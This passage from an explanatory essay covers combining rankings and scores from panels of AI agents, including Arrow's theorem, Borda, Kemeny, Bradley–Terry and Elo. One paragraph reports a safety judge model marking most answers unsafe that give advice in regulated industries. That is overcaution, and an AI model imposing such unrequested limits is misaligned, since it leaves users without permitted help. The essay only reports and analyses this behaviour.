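Giving the agents the same information tests whether they disagree because they know different things. The Thai examiners already had identical materials, so missing documents don't explain their split. Agreement after sharing information is harder to interpret, because the agents may be copying one another or relying on the same misleading document. Their rankings are therefore worth collecting both before and after sharing, as in Karge and colleagues' model, where people rank the options on their own before seeing the AI's advice.

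Stable blocs are another clue that agents are applying different standards, because independent mistakes should divide a panel differently from one item to the next, whereas agents with different standards tend to divide along the same lines. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the safety of answers to requests such as those for advice in regulated industries. Unlike the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Fact-checking the answers wouldn't refute this position, because it concerns what models ought to do. Haiku's safety verdicts on the same answers in six languages matched only 80% of the time, so some of its disagreement with the other models is probably noise rather than the result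 of a different standard.

Blocs can also form around a shared false belief, especially among models with similar training. Questions with known answers help distinguish these cases. A bloc that does badly on relevant factual questions may lack knowledge, while one that does as well as the others but keeps disagreeing on open questions more likely has different aims. No single test is decisive, and both explanations may apply to the same bloc.

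### When several answers are defensible

Some apparent disagreements come from forcing agents to choose one answer. An agent deciding whether a comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, because the context is missing or the definition of toxicity is vague. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Two raters with the same view of such a comment can give opposite answers if they have to pick one.

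Suppose 60% of raters answer "yes" and 40% answer "no". They may all be sure of their answers, or they may all find both answers defensible and lean towards "yes" 60% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these possibilities unless the task has an option for every case where more than one answer is defensible, such as a "maybe" with clear instructions on when to use it.

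This matters when developers choose an AI judge by how often it agrees with people. The researchers tested nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked each model to pick one answer and to list every answer that could reasonably apply. When more than one answer could apply, the models chose between them quite differently. On one task about the fluency of summaries, models that picked the negative answer had an estimated 10% to 53% chance of also accepting the positive one, depending on the model.

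Guerdan and colleagues then picked judges by various measures of agreement with people and tested how well those judges filtered content and estimated how common a property is. Judges picked by forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges picked by comparing the full sets of acceptable answers. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Mistral Small was the best at matching people's decisions about toxic comments but came seventh on forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on forced choices but was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching people's decisions.

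However, the researchers simulated people's sets of acceptable answers. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions, based on how the models behaved, about which other answers people would have accepted. The 31% is the worst result under those assumptions, and real people might produce a smaller gap. The best forced-choice measure compares the distribution of people's answers with the distribution of the judge's answers over repeated runs. It did nearly as well as the researchers' own measure when the assumed chance that a person would also accept the positive answer stayed below about 20% to 30%.

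Pooling people's answers into one label can also mislead by making AI judges appear to match or surpass people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, reports that this often happened when the human raters disagreed with each other.

Collecting every acceptable answer takes more effort, but Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced choices and full sets of acceptable answers for just 100 items worked almost as well as having both for the whole dataset. Somebody then has to decide how to treat items with more than one acceptable answer. A moderator of a children's forum may want to hide any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a moderator of a political forum may want to hide only the clear cases. When raters must pick a single answer, they make this decision for both moderators.

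## Voting rules and why each has a fault

A developer who knows what a combined ranking is for must still choose an aggregation rule, and reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose five agents rank three plans for fixing a bug. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A.

### Four rules and one profile

*Pairwise majority* takes two items at a time and ranks the one that more agents prefer above the other. Three of the five agents prefer A to B and A to C, and all five prefer B to C, so the order is A, B, C. Plan A is the *Condorcet winner* because it beats both of the others.

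*Borda's rule* gives each item points for its position in each ranking. With three items, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Plan A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The combined order is B, A, C.

*Copeland's rule* gives each item one point for every other item it beats by majority and half a point for every tie. A beats two plans, B beats one and C beats none, so the ranking is again A, B, C.

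*Kemeny's rule* looks at every possible order and picks the one with the smallest total Kendall distance to the agents' rankings:

| Order | Distance to each A, B, C ranking (three agents) | Distance to each B, C, A ranking (two agents) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 | 11 |

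So three rules put A first and Borda's puts B first. The case for A is that a majority prefers it to each alternative. But two agents rank A last and none ranks B last, which favors B. Jean-Charles de Borda and Condorcet had a similar dispute in the 18th century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* finds good arguments on both sides.

### How a losing plan can decide the winner

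Suppose three agents rank the options A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. Every agent ranks C below B, but including C changes the Borda winner from A to B. The first three agents each give A one point more than B, for a total of 3. The other two each give B two points more than A, because they rank C between B and A, for a total of 4, so B wins by one point. Without C, each agent gives its favourite one point more than the other option, and A wins by 3 to 2.

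The position of C may carry some information, because an agent that ranks another plan between B and A may see a bigger difference between them than an agent that ranks one directly after the other. But the difference in points also depends on which plans are submitted. If a careless agent added four near-copies of C, the two agents would each give B six points more than A without changing their minds about either.

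This happens with real leaderboards. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each measurement in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the language models being tested. It uses results from HELM MMLU, which covers exam questions in 57 subjects, and ranks the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as Borda's rule. In world history, Claude 3 Opus came third. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding one model reversed the order of at least two existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

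### Cycles

Pairwise majority avoids this problem, because the contest between A and B doesn't involve C. Its own fault appears in an example that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose there are three agents with these rankings:

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each agent's own ranking is consistent.

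Because of the cycle, the winner of a knockout tournament depends on the order of the comparisons, so whoever sets the order determines which plan wins. If the panel compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C wins. Starting with B and C makes A the winner, and starting with A and C makes B the winner.

The other three rules also produce ties. Each plan gets 3 points under Borda's rule and one win under Copeland's. Under Kemeny's rule, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB each have a total distance of 4. A tie is arguably the right result, since nothing in the profile distinguishes the plans.

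Gordienko and colleagues found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 HELM subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The problem is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers searched many combinations of models and measurements in each subject and counted the subject if they found a single cycle.

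### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based on rankings alone can avoid all such faults. The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it, concerns a fixed set of at least three items and a fixed, finite set of voters, of whom there must be at least two. Rankings may include ties. No aggregation rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

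- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings. A developer can then add a new model or persona to the panel without first checking what its rankings look like. Five agents ranking three items can produce 13⁵ = 371,293 combinations, counting ties.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. A system that tries the best plan first and moves down the list when a plan fails needs such a ranking.
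- *Weak Pareto*: if every agent ranks one item above another, so does the result.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no agent whose strict preferences always appear in the result, whatever the other agents prefer. This excludes the rule "use the strongest model's ranking and ignore the rest".
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of two items in the result depends only on how each agent orders those two. If the agents change their minds about C alone, the order of A and B stays the same.

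Let $R_i$ be agent $i$'s ranking and $f(R_1,\dots,R_n)$ the combined ranking. Independence requires that if, for every agent $i$, $R_i$ and $R_i'$ order $x$ and $y$ the same way, then $f(R_1,\dots,R_n)$ and $f(R_1',\dots,R_n')$ also order $x$ and $y$ the same way.

Independence compares two profiles of the same items, so deleting C doesn't quite test it. Arrow arguably confuses deletion with independence in his own illustration, where a candidate dies after the vote. A proper test keeps all three plans and has the two agents who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. No agent changes its order of A and B, but A now overtakes B, with 8 Borda points while B still has 7, so Borda's rule violates independence.

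Some of the five conditions are more attractive than others for a panel of AI agents. If the aim is to estimate a correct order and one agent is far more accurate than the rest, the best rule may be a dictatorship, which always adopts that agent's ranking. A dictatorship is much harder to justify when the agents have conflicting values.

### Why the conditions clash

The usual proof shows that a rule with the other four properties must have a dictator. A group of agents is *decisive* if the result ranks one item above another whenever everyone in the group does. Weak Pareto makes the whole panel decisive.

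Now split any decisive group of two or more agents into two parts, and give everyone rankings in Condorcet's pattern. The first part ranks A, B, C, the second ranks B, C, A, and any agents outside the group rank C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the result must put B above C. It must also say something about A and C:

- If it puts A above C, the first part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else.
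- If it puts C above A or level with it, then B is above A, because B is above C. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part has prevailed against everyone else.

By independence, the part that prevailed on that pair would still prevail however the agents ranked the remaining item. It is also decisive on other pairs. Suppose the first part can always get A above C when everyone else disagrees. If it ranks A, C, D in that order and everyone else puts C above both A and D, the result has A above C, and C above D by unanimity, so A is above D. This holds whichever way the other agents rank A and D, so the first part is decisive on that pair too. Similar steps cover every pair, so a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a single agent, who is a dictator.

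Condorcet's cycle is thus the core of the proof as well as an example. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) show that any rule with the four properties other than social ordering must produce a cycle for some profile, and that at least one such cycle includes all the items. No plan can be ranked first when the cycle includes every plan, whereas a cycle among only three may leave a fourth that beats them all.

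Requiring slightly less of the combined ranking doesn't help much. A rule could require only that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Ties wouldn't have to carry over, so A could tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks above C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule satisfying Arrow's other conditions gives some group of agents joint control, so that an item ranks above another whenever the whole group prefers it. Each member of the group also has a veto. If the group is the whole panel, a single agent that prefers B to A can stop A from ranking above B.

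### What each rule gives up

Pairwise majority does not always produce a ranking, so it fails the social ordering condition, but it meets the other four. Borda's, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules always produce a ranking (Kemeny's sometimes needs a tie-break), but all three fail the independence condition.

Copeland's and Kemeny's rules also have this fault, but the five-agent example doesn't show it because it has no cycle. Suppose instead that, of seven agents, two rank the plans A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 2. Kemeny's rule gives B, C, A, with a total distance of 8, overriding the narrowest of the three majorities. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. If the last two agents switch to A, C, B, both rules return A, B, C, even though no agent has changed its order of A and B.

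| Rule | Five agents | Condorcet's three agents | Seven agents | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A, B, C | cycle | cycle | social ordering |
| Borda | B, A, C | three-way tie | B, C, A | independence |
| Copeland | A, B, C | three-way tie | three-way tie | independence |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | three orders tie | B, C, A | independence |

Copeland's and Kemeny's rules also violate independence, but with less harm than Borda's. When the majority preferences contain no cycles or ties, both rules return the majority order, so a poor plan like C can't reverse the top two. Felsenthal (2010) examined 17 voting procedures for 14 kinds of undesirable outcome and considered these two the most desirable for electing one candidate.

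It is also unclear how much independence matters. One argument for it is that rules that violate it are open to strategic voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie argues against it on the grounds that the "irrelevant" alternatives are often relevant. In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were as observable as their opinions of Al Gore and George W. Bush, and it isn't obvious why a voting rule should ignore opinions of Nader when it compares Gore and Bush.

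### When Kemeny's rule is the best estimate

Mackie's point is stronger when the panel is estimating a correct order. Condorcet imagined voters who judge each pair of items separately and get it right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. Suppose an agent starts again whenever its answers form a cycle. If the true order is $r$, the probability that the agent submits the ranking $\sigma_i$ is then

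$$P(\sigma_i \mid r) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma_i,\,r)}}{Z}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $d$ is the Kendall distance and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $n$ independent agents, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n \mid r) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma_1,\,r)+\dots+d(\sigma_n,\,r)}}{Z^n}.$$

Since $\varphi$ is less than 1 and $Z$ is the same for every $r$, this probability is highest for the order with the smallest total distance, which is Kemeny's.

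The most likely order may still not be very likely. Suppose that $p$ = 0.68 and that all six orders of the plans were equally likely before the votes. Given the votes of the original five agents, the order A, B, C has a probability of 58%, and Borda's order, B, A, C, has a probability of 27%.

The seven-agent example shows why an estimate should sometimes violate independence. Four of the seven agents prefer A to B, but the same calculation gives a 72% chance that B is really better. The direct evidence for A is a single extra vote. The indirect evidence for B is stronger, because B clearly beats C and C clearly beats A. A rule that satisfied independence would have to ignore this indirect evidence.

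If the agents disagree because their values differ, this argument does not apply, and Kemeny's order is only the compromise with the fewest pairwise disagreements. Even when the agents are estimating a true ranking, the noise model may be wrong. It assumes all neighbouring items are equally easy to confuse, whereas real judges make many more mistakes when two items are close in quality. It also assumes the agents make their mistakes independently.

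In Plackett–Luce, another common model, each agent chooses its first item with probability proportional to the item's strength, then chooses the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. The most likely order under this model can differ from Kemeny's.

Kemeny's rule can also be slow to compute. Ten answers have about 3.6 million possible orders, which a computer can check easily, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Some methods are much faster than checking every order, but the problem is *NP-hard*, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every long list.

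Approximations often come close to the ranking Kemeny's rule gives. *Soft condorcet optimization for ranking of general agents* describes a method that rates each item numerically. Across 865 sets of rankings from a public archive, its orders differed from Kemeny's on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs. Computing time is not a good reason to avoid Kemeny's rule when a panel ranks only a handful of answers or plans.

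### Panels whose rankings follow a pattern

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to cope with every possible profile. A panel that never produces a profile like Condorcet's may be able to use pairwise majority safely. (Asking for numerical scores instead of rankings is another way out of the theorem.)

The best-known safe pattern is a *single-peaked* profile. Suppose an odd number of agents rank drafts of 100, 300 and 900 words and care only about length. Each agent has an ideal length and likes a draft less the further it is from that length in either direction, so no agent puts the 300-word draft last. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority votes then produce a ranking, and that the favourite of the agent with the median ideal length comes first.

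The original five agents fit this pattern if the plans lie along a line in the order A, B, C. Three agents favour A and two favour B, so the median agent's favourite is A. Borda's rule still puts B first, so the pattern fixes the fault in pairwise majority but not the one in Borda's rule.

With an even number of agents, majority comparisons can be inconsistent even when the rankings are single-peaked. Suppose one agent ranks the plans C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. Plan A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A loses to C because both agents prefer C. One solution is to add a fixed ranking that is single-peaked along the same line, which counts as an extra vote and makes the total odd.

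Amartya Sen found a more general condition in 1966. Every set of three items must include one that no agent ranks first among the three, one that no agent ranks second, or one that no agent ranks last. When this holds, with an odd number of agents and no ties, majorities always form a ranking. Condorcet's example does not meet this condition because each plan comes first once, second once and last once. A single-peaked profile meets it because the middle item of any three is never ranked last.

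Gordienko and colleagues consider Sen's condition too technical to interpret in benchmarks, so they tested for single-peaked profiles and two other patterns. In a *group-separable* profile, any set of items contains a group that every voter ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. In *near-agreement*, no two voters differ on the order of more than one pair. They checked every combination of 83 sets of models, 42 sets of measurements and all 57 HELM subjects, for a total of 198,702 profiles. Majorities formed a ranking in 93.7% of them, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes.

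The results depended heavily on what the voters measured:

| Three measurements | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majorities form a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The accuracy measurements are nearly identical, differing mainly in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. The patterns were therefore most common where the measurements disagreed least. They also became rarer as more models were ranked. With three measurements, 92.6% of profiles were single-peaked for three models, but only 22.6% for nine.

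Even when accuracy, speed and brevity each favoured a different model, about a third of the profiles still satisfied at least one of the conditions. In questions on human ageing, for example, the older of two GPT-4 versions was best only for brevity, but it came second on accuracy and speed, so it beat each of its two rivals on two of the three measurements.

AI agents' rankings are most likely to fit a safe pattern when all the agents judge the same quality, such as how cautious a reply should be. They are less likely to fit one when a reply can be clear but wrong, or correct but rude, and the agents weigh these faults differently. Agents also make random errors, and one misplaced option can break the pattern. There is some evidence that discussion brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked, but agents that discuss their rankings may just copy one another.

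The patterns guarantee that majorities form a ranking, but majorities can also form one without them, so a developer can check the majorities directly. If they don't form a ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a Condorcet winner or, if there isn't one, reporting the smallest group of items in which every member beats every item outside it. They tried this on 80 OpenML datasets, comparing seven classifiers on accuracy and two running times. Only four datasets fit any of the patterns, but majorities formed a ranking on 40. Another 21 had a Condorcet winner, and on 18 of the remaining 19 the smallest group left out at least one classifier.

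A ranking without cycles can still depend on which questions are used. When the researchers resampled the HELM questions and recalculated accuracy, speed and brevity, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

### Choosing a rule by its consistency

Since every rule has a fault, a developer needs some way of choosing one, preferably without looking at who wins. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose choosing the rule whose result would change least if someone collected the rankings again from similar voters. Usually there is only one set of rankings, so they imitate a second collection by splitting the first:

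1. Toss a coin for each agent to put it in one of two groups.
2. Apply every candidate rule to each group separately.
3. For each rule, take the Kendall distance between the two results, and add half a point for each pair that is tied in either result.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average.

Two precautions stop useless rules from winning. A rule that always returned A, B, C would be perfectly consistent, so candidate rules must treat all items alike and all agents alike. Ties carry a half-point penalty because otherwise a rule that always declared a tie would also be consistent.

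Across all 32 possible splits in the five-agent example, Borda's rule has an average disagreement of 1.13 pairs and Copeland's has 1.41. The procedure therefore chooses Borda's rule, which ranks B first even though a majority prefers A. Copeland's result often changes from A, B, C to B, C, A when the two dissenting agents are in the same group, while Borda's tends to change less. This suggests that Borda's result is more repeatable, but it doesn't show that B is the better plan.

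Berker and colleagues generated artificial rankings from a known true order, with each of 100 voters ranking 10 of 100 items. The most consistent rule also produced the ranking closest to the true order. With Condorcet's kind of noise, that was Kemeny's rule. With Plackett–Luce noise, it was the rule that picks the most likely order under that model. The procedure can therefore be used to find a suitable rule when the correct noise model is unknown.

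They also applied it to real rankings. Researchers who apply to use the ALMA radio telescope in Chile rank one another's proposals, ten per reviewer. Borda's rule was about as consistent as the best alternatives there, and ignoring each proposal's highest and lowest ranks made the results less consistent. Kemeny's rule did notably worse. However, with more than 1,600 proposals, the computer had to stop searching after 15 minutes per split and use the best order it had found, so the incomplete search may explain the poor result instead of the rule itself. In 21 of 25 US city elections, at least one rule gave identical results for both halves of the voters, but it was not always the same rule.

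Choosing rules has an impossibility theorem of its own. Berker and colleagues consider three reasonable requirements for a procedure that treats all voters alike:

- If every voter's ranking is turned upside down, the chosen scoring rule should be turned upside down too.
- If only the first places carry any information, the procedure should choose the rule that counts only first places.
- If the procedure chooses the same rule for two separate panels, it should choose that rule for the combined panel.

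No procedure can meet all three requirements, and the paper's procedure fails the third. Moving an item up in some rankings can also lower it in the combined ranking, because the change may lead the procedure to choose a different rule that places the item lower. Such failures were rare in the paper's tests.

Step 4 of the procedure only estimates the average, usually from ten splits in the experiments, so a close result could depend on which splits were used. The procedure also suits a panel of five poorly, because it tests each rule on groups of about two or three agents, and the most consistent rule for groups that small may not be the most consistent for five. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* names the development and evaluation of AI agents as critical applications in its abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but the 2025 experiments used data from human reviewers and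 voters, sports results and artificial data.

The most serious problem for AI panels is that the two groups are halves of the same panel. If all the agents favour plans that sound confident, both halves will too, and a rule that reproduces this bias will look very consistent.

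## Scores instead of ranks and whether they compare between agents

Borda's rule treats every step down a ranking as equally large, so near-copies of a plan could change the result. An agent that scores each plan from 1 to 10 can report how large the steps are.

Averaging the scores then seems to avoid Arrow's theorem. It produces a ranking from every combination of scores, respects unanimity, and doesn't let any single agent dictate the result. It also meets a version of independence, because the order of A and B depends only on the scores for A and B. Adding a poor plan C doesn't change their order, provided that the agents don't rescore A and B when they see C. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that use only rankings.

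### One agent against two

Suppose three agents give these scores:

| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5.67 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 10 | 8.00 |

Two of the three agents prefer A, but the mean puts B first. Scores are useful here if agent 3 has noticed that plan A would delete the user's files, because one serious objection ought to outweigh two slight preferences. But agent 3 may use the ends of the scale for any difference, however small, in which case B comes first only because of how agent 3 uses the scale.

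If Agent 3's other scores usually lie between 5 and 8, the 1 looks like a serious objection, but if they are mostly 1s and 10s, it probably isn't. This isn't conclusive, because an agent that gives extreme scores everywhere could really have stronger preferences about everything.

Scores from different agents are much easier to compare when they estimate something measurable, such as how many of ten tests a plan will pass. A developer can then run the tests on some plans, compare the results with each agent's scores, and correct the scales. This check isn't possible when the scores express how much each agent, or the user it represents, wants a plan.

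### What standardising repairs and what it erases

A common remedy is to *standardise* each agent's scores by subtracting that agent's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If one agent scores three plans 10, 7 and 1, and another scores them 6, 5 and 3, both sets become 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. This fixes the problem if the agents hold the same opinion and one just spreads its scores more. Standardising also removes leniency, though an agent that adds 2 points to every score can change the order of the means only if the agents score different items.

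But if the first agent really cares three times as much, standardising removes the information that the scores were supposed to add. It also magnifies trivial differences, so an agent that scores three plans 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 has as much influence as one that considers a plan disastrous. With only two plans, standardising keeps only the order, because each agent's scores become 1 and −1. Averaging the standardised scores then gives the same result as a majority vote, and A wins.

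Standardising can also bring back a fault of Borda's rule that scores seemed to avoid, in which adding a plan that no agent ranks above any other changes the winner. Suppose all three agents score a new plan, C, at 1. The raw means of A and B stay the same, but the standardised mean is now 0.83 for B and 0.34 for A, so B overtakes A.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether scores can be compared between people. They call the value of an outcome to a person its *utility*. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow assumes that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics, so he uses only each person's order of preference.

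Sen (1999), in the Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, points out that Arrow's theorem still holds when we measure how strongly each person prefers the options, if those measurements can't be compared between people. If the three agents' scales can't be compared, rescaling one agent's scores shouldn't change the result. But multiplying the scores of agents 1 and 2 by 9 and subtracting 62 turns 8 and 7 into 10 and 1, and dividing agent 3's scores by 9 and adding 62/9 turns 1 and 10 into 7 and 8. The mean is then 9 for A and 3.33 for B, so the winner changes from B to A.

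Such a rewriting can turn an agent's scores for two plans into any other pair of scores in the same order. If a rule compares two plans using only their scores, and its result doesn't change under rewriting, it can therefore use only each agent's order, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Blackorby and Bossert argue that the most promising way out is to allow comparisons between people.

Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes two kinds of comparison in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Adding utilities requires comparable *differences*, which means a point must be worth the same to everyone, though people's scales may have different zeros. Judging an outcome by its effect on the worst-off person requires comparable *levels*. In the example, the lowest score is 1 for A and 7 for B, so B is better for the worst-off agent if agent 3's 1 really is a lower level of utility than the others' 7. Sen notes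 that comparing levels alone is enough to escape Arrow's theorem.

Choices between gambles can measure the relative sizes of the gaps within one agent's preferences. If the scores 10, 7 and 1 measure utility, the agent should be indifferent between getting the middle plan for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best plan and a one-third chance of the worst. But an agent that scores the same plans 6, 5 and 3 should be indifferent too. The two agents would make the same choices between any gambles on these plans, so their choices can't show whether one cares more.

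Harsanyi thinks sceptics exaggerate the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. Someone with a spare concert ticket, for example, usually has a decent idea which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi attributes differences in people's utilities to their upbringing, experience and genes, which he thinks shape everyone's utilities through the same psychological laws. We know little about those laws, so he regards our comparisons as error-prone but still meaningful. He accepts that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much other people enjoy an obscure kind of abstract art.

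The analogy only partly holds for AI agents. A developer knows an agent's configuration far more exactly than anyone knows a friend's upbringing, but it is unclear what it would mean, in terms of those configurations, for one agent to care more than another. If the agents represent users, a developer can compare the users' stakes instead. For example, a user who would lose a week's work under plan A has more at stake than two users who slightly prefer plan A's layout.

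Such comparisons don't have to be precise. Sen's example is that Nero clearly gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost, even without an exact scale for anyone's gains or losses. In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 favour A by 2 points in total and agent 3 favours B by 9, so B has the higher total if one of agent 3's points is worth more than two ninths of one of theirs. A developer who is confident that agent 3 doesn't exaggerate that much can choose B without knowing exactly how the agents' points compare.

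### One score per item from everyone's comparisons

Another approach is to collect only pairwise choices, pool them across agents and work out scores for the items. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

An item with three times another's strength should win 75% of their comparisons. (Writing $s_i = e^{\theta_i}$ gives the version in which the chance depends on the difference in scores.)

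Developers usually choose the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. At that point, every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, $w_i$:

$$w_i = \sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij}\,\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) describes a simple way to find the strengths when ranking research proposals:

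1. Give every item the same strength.
2. Replace each $s_i$ with $w_i \big/ \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{n_{ij}}{s_i+s_j}$, counting a tie as half a win.
3. Rescale the strengths so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths stop changing.

If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the final order is the order of total wins. A stronger item has a better chance than a weaker one against each other opponent, and it is also more likely to win when the two meet, so its expected wins are higher. Since expected and actual wins are equal, its actual wins are higher too. When the comparisons come from complete rankings, total wins are also Borda points, because an item earns one point for each item below it. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) both prove this equivalence and credit it to Siththaranjan and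 colleagues.

In the five-agent example, A has 6 wins, B has 7 and C has 2, so the Bradley–Terry model repeats Borda's order of B, A, C. The best-fitting strengths are about 0.38 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.11 for C:

| Comparison | Agents that prefer the first plan | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

None of the predictions is close. The model assumes that all the choices reflect one shared quality plus noise, and no single set of strengths can reproduce these three percentages. The resulting fit makes B the favourite against A, although most agents prefer A.

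The result also depends on how often the developer tests each pair. If each agent compares A with B three times, giving the same answer each time, and makes the other comparisons once, the model ranks A first and predicts a 53% chance that it is preferred to B, even though no agent's preferences have changed.

The strengths also don't necessarily measure how much the agents care. If all five agents slightly prefer B to C and always choose B, the data look the same as if they thought C was terrible. A slight preference produces a small difference in strength only if the agents sometimes choose C.

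### Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization

*Elo*, a rating system from chess that is now common on AI leaderboards, uses the same model in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Fitting Elo to the five agents' choices puts B about 53 points above A, even though A is the Condorcet winner. *Soft condorcet optimization for ranking of general agents* uses this profile, with different letters, as an example of Elo failing to rank the Condorcet winner first.

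Its alternative, Soft Condorcet Optimization, chooses ratings $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{a \ne b} \frac{N(a,b)}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}},$$

where $N(a,b)$ is the number of agents that prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\tau$ controls how smooth the function is. If $a$'s rating is far above $b$'s, the agents that prefer $a$ add almost nothing to the sum. If it is far below, each adds almost 1. With widely spaced ratings, the sum is therefore almost the total Kendall distance that Kemeny's rule minimises. In the five-agent example, it approaches 4 for the order A, B, C and 5 for B, A, C.

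In Soft Condorcet Optimization, a Condorcet winner always gets the highest permitted rating when the sum of penalties is minimised. More agents prefer it to any given rival than the reverse, so raising its rating removes more from the sum than it adds. Elo doesn't guarantee this because its penalty for an error has no upper limit. Two agents prefer C to A, and their combined penalty under Elo keeps growing as A's rating rises further above C's, but under Soft Condorcet Optimization it never exceeds 2.

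However, the guarantee applies only to the lowest possible value of $L$, and the usual search method can get stuck at a higher one. In tests on archived rankings with up to 500 items, the method put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of items. With more than 500 items, it did so in 56% of cases.

On the 865 smaller profiles, the average distance from Kemeny's order was zero for two or three items and highest for six, at 4.3% of pairs, or about two thirds of one pair out of fifteen. In simulated contests, the method also came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met.

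Its advantage on real games was smaller. The researchers ranked players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, and used the ranking to predict the results of 3,000 other games. At its best, the method misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each game, compared with 8.34 for Elo. A variant did slightly better, at 8.05, even though it puts B ahead of the Condorcet winner in the five-agent example, as Elo does. So a method that puts the Condorcet winner first doesn't necessarily predict best. The ratings also serve only to sort the items, so they don't show how strongly the agents prefer one to another.

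### What it costs to see only choices

*Distortion* measures how much a rule can lose by using rankings or pairwise choices instead of utilities. It is the worst-case value of

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best item}}{\text{average utility of the item that the rule picks}}.$$

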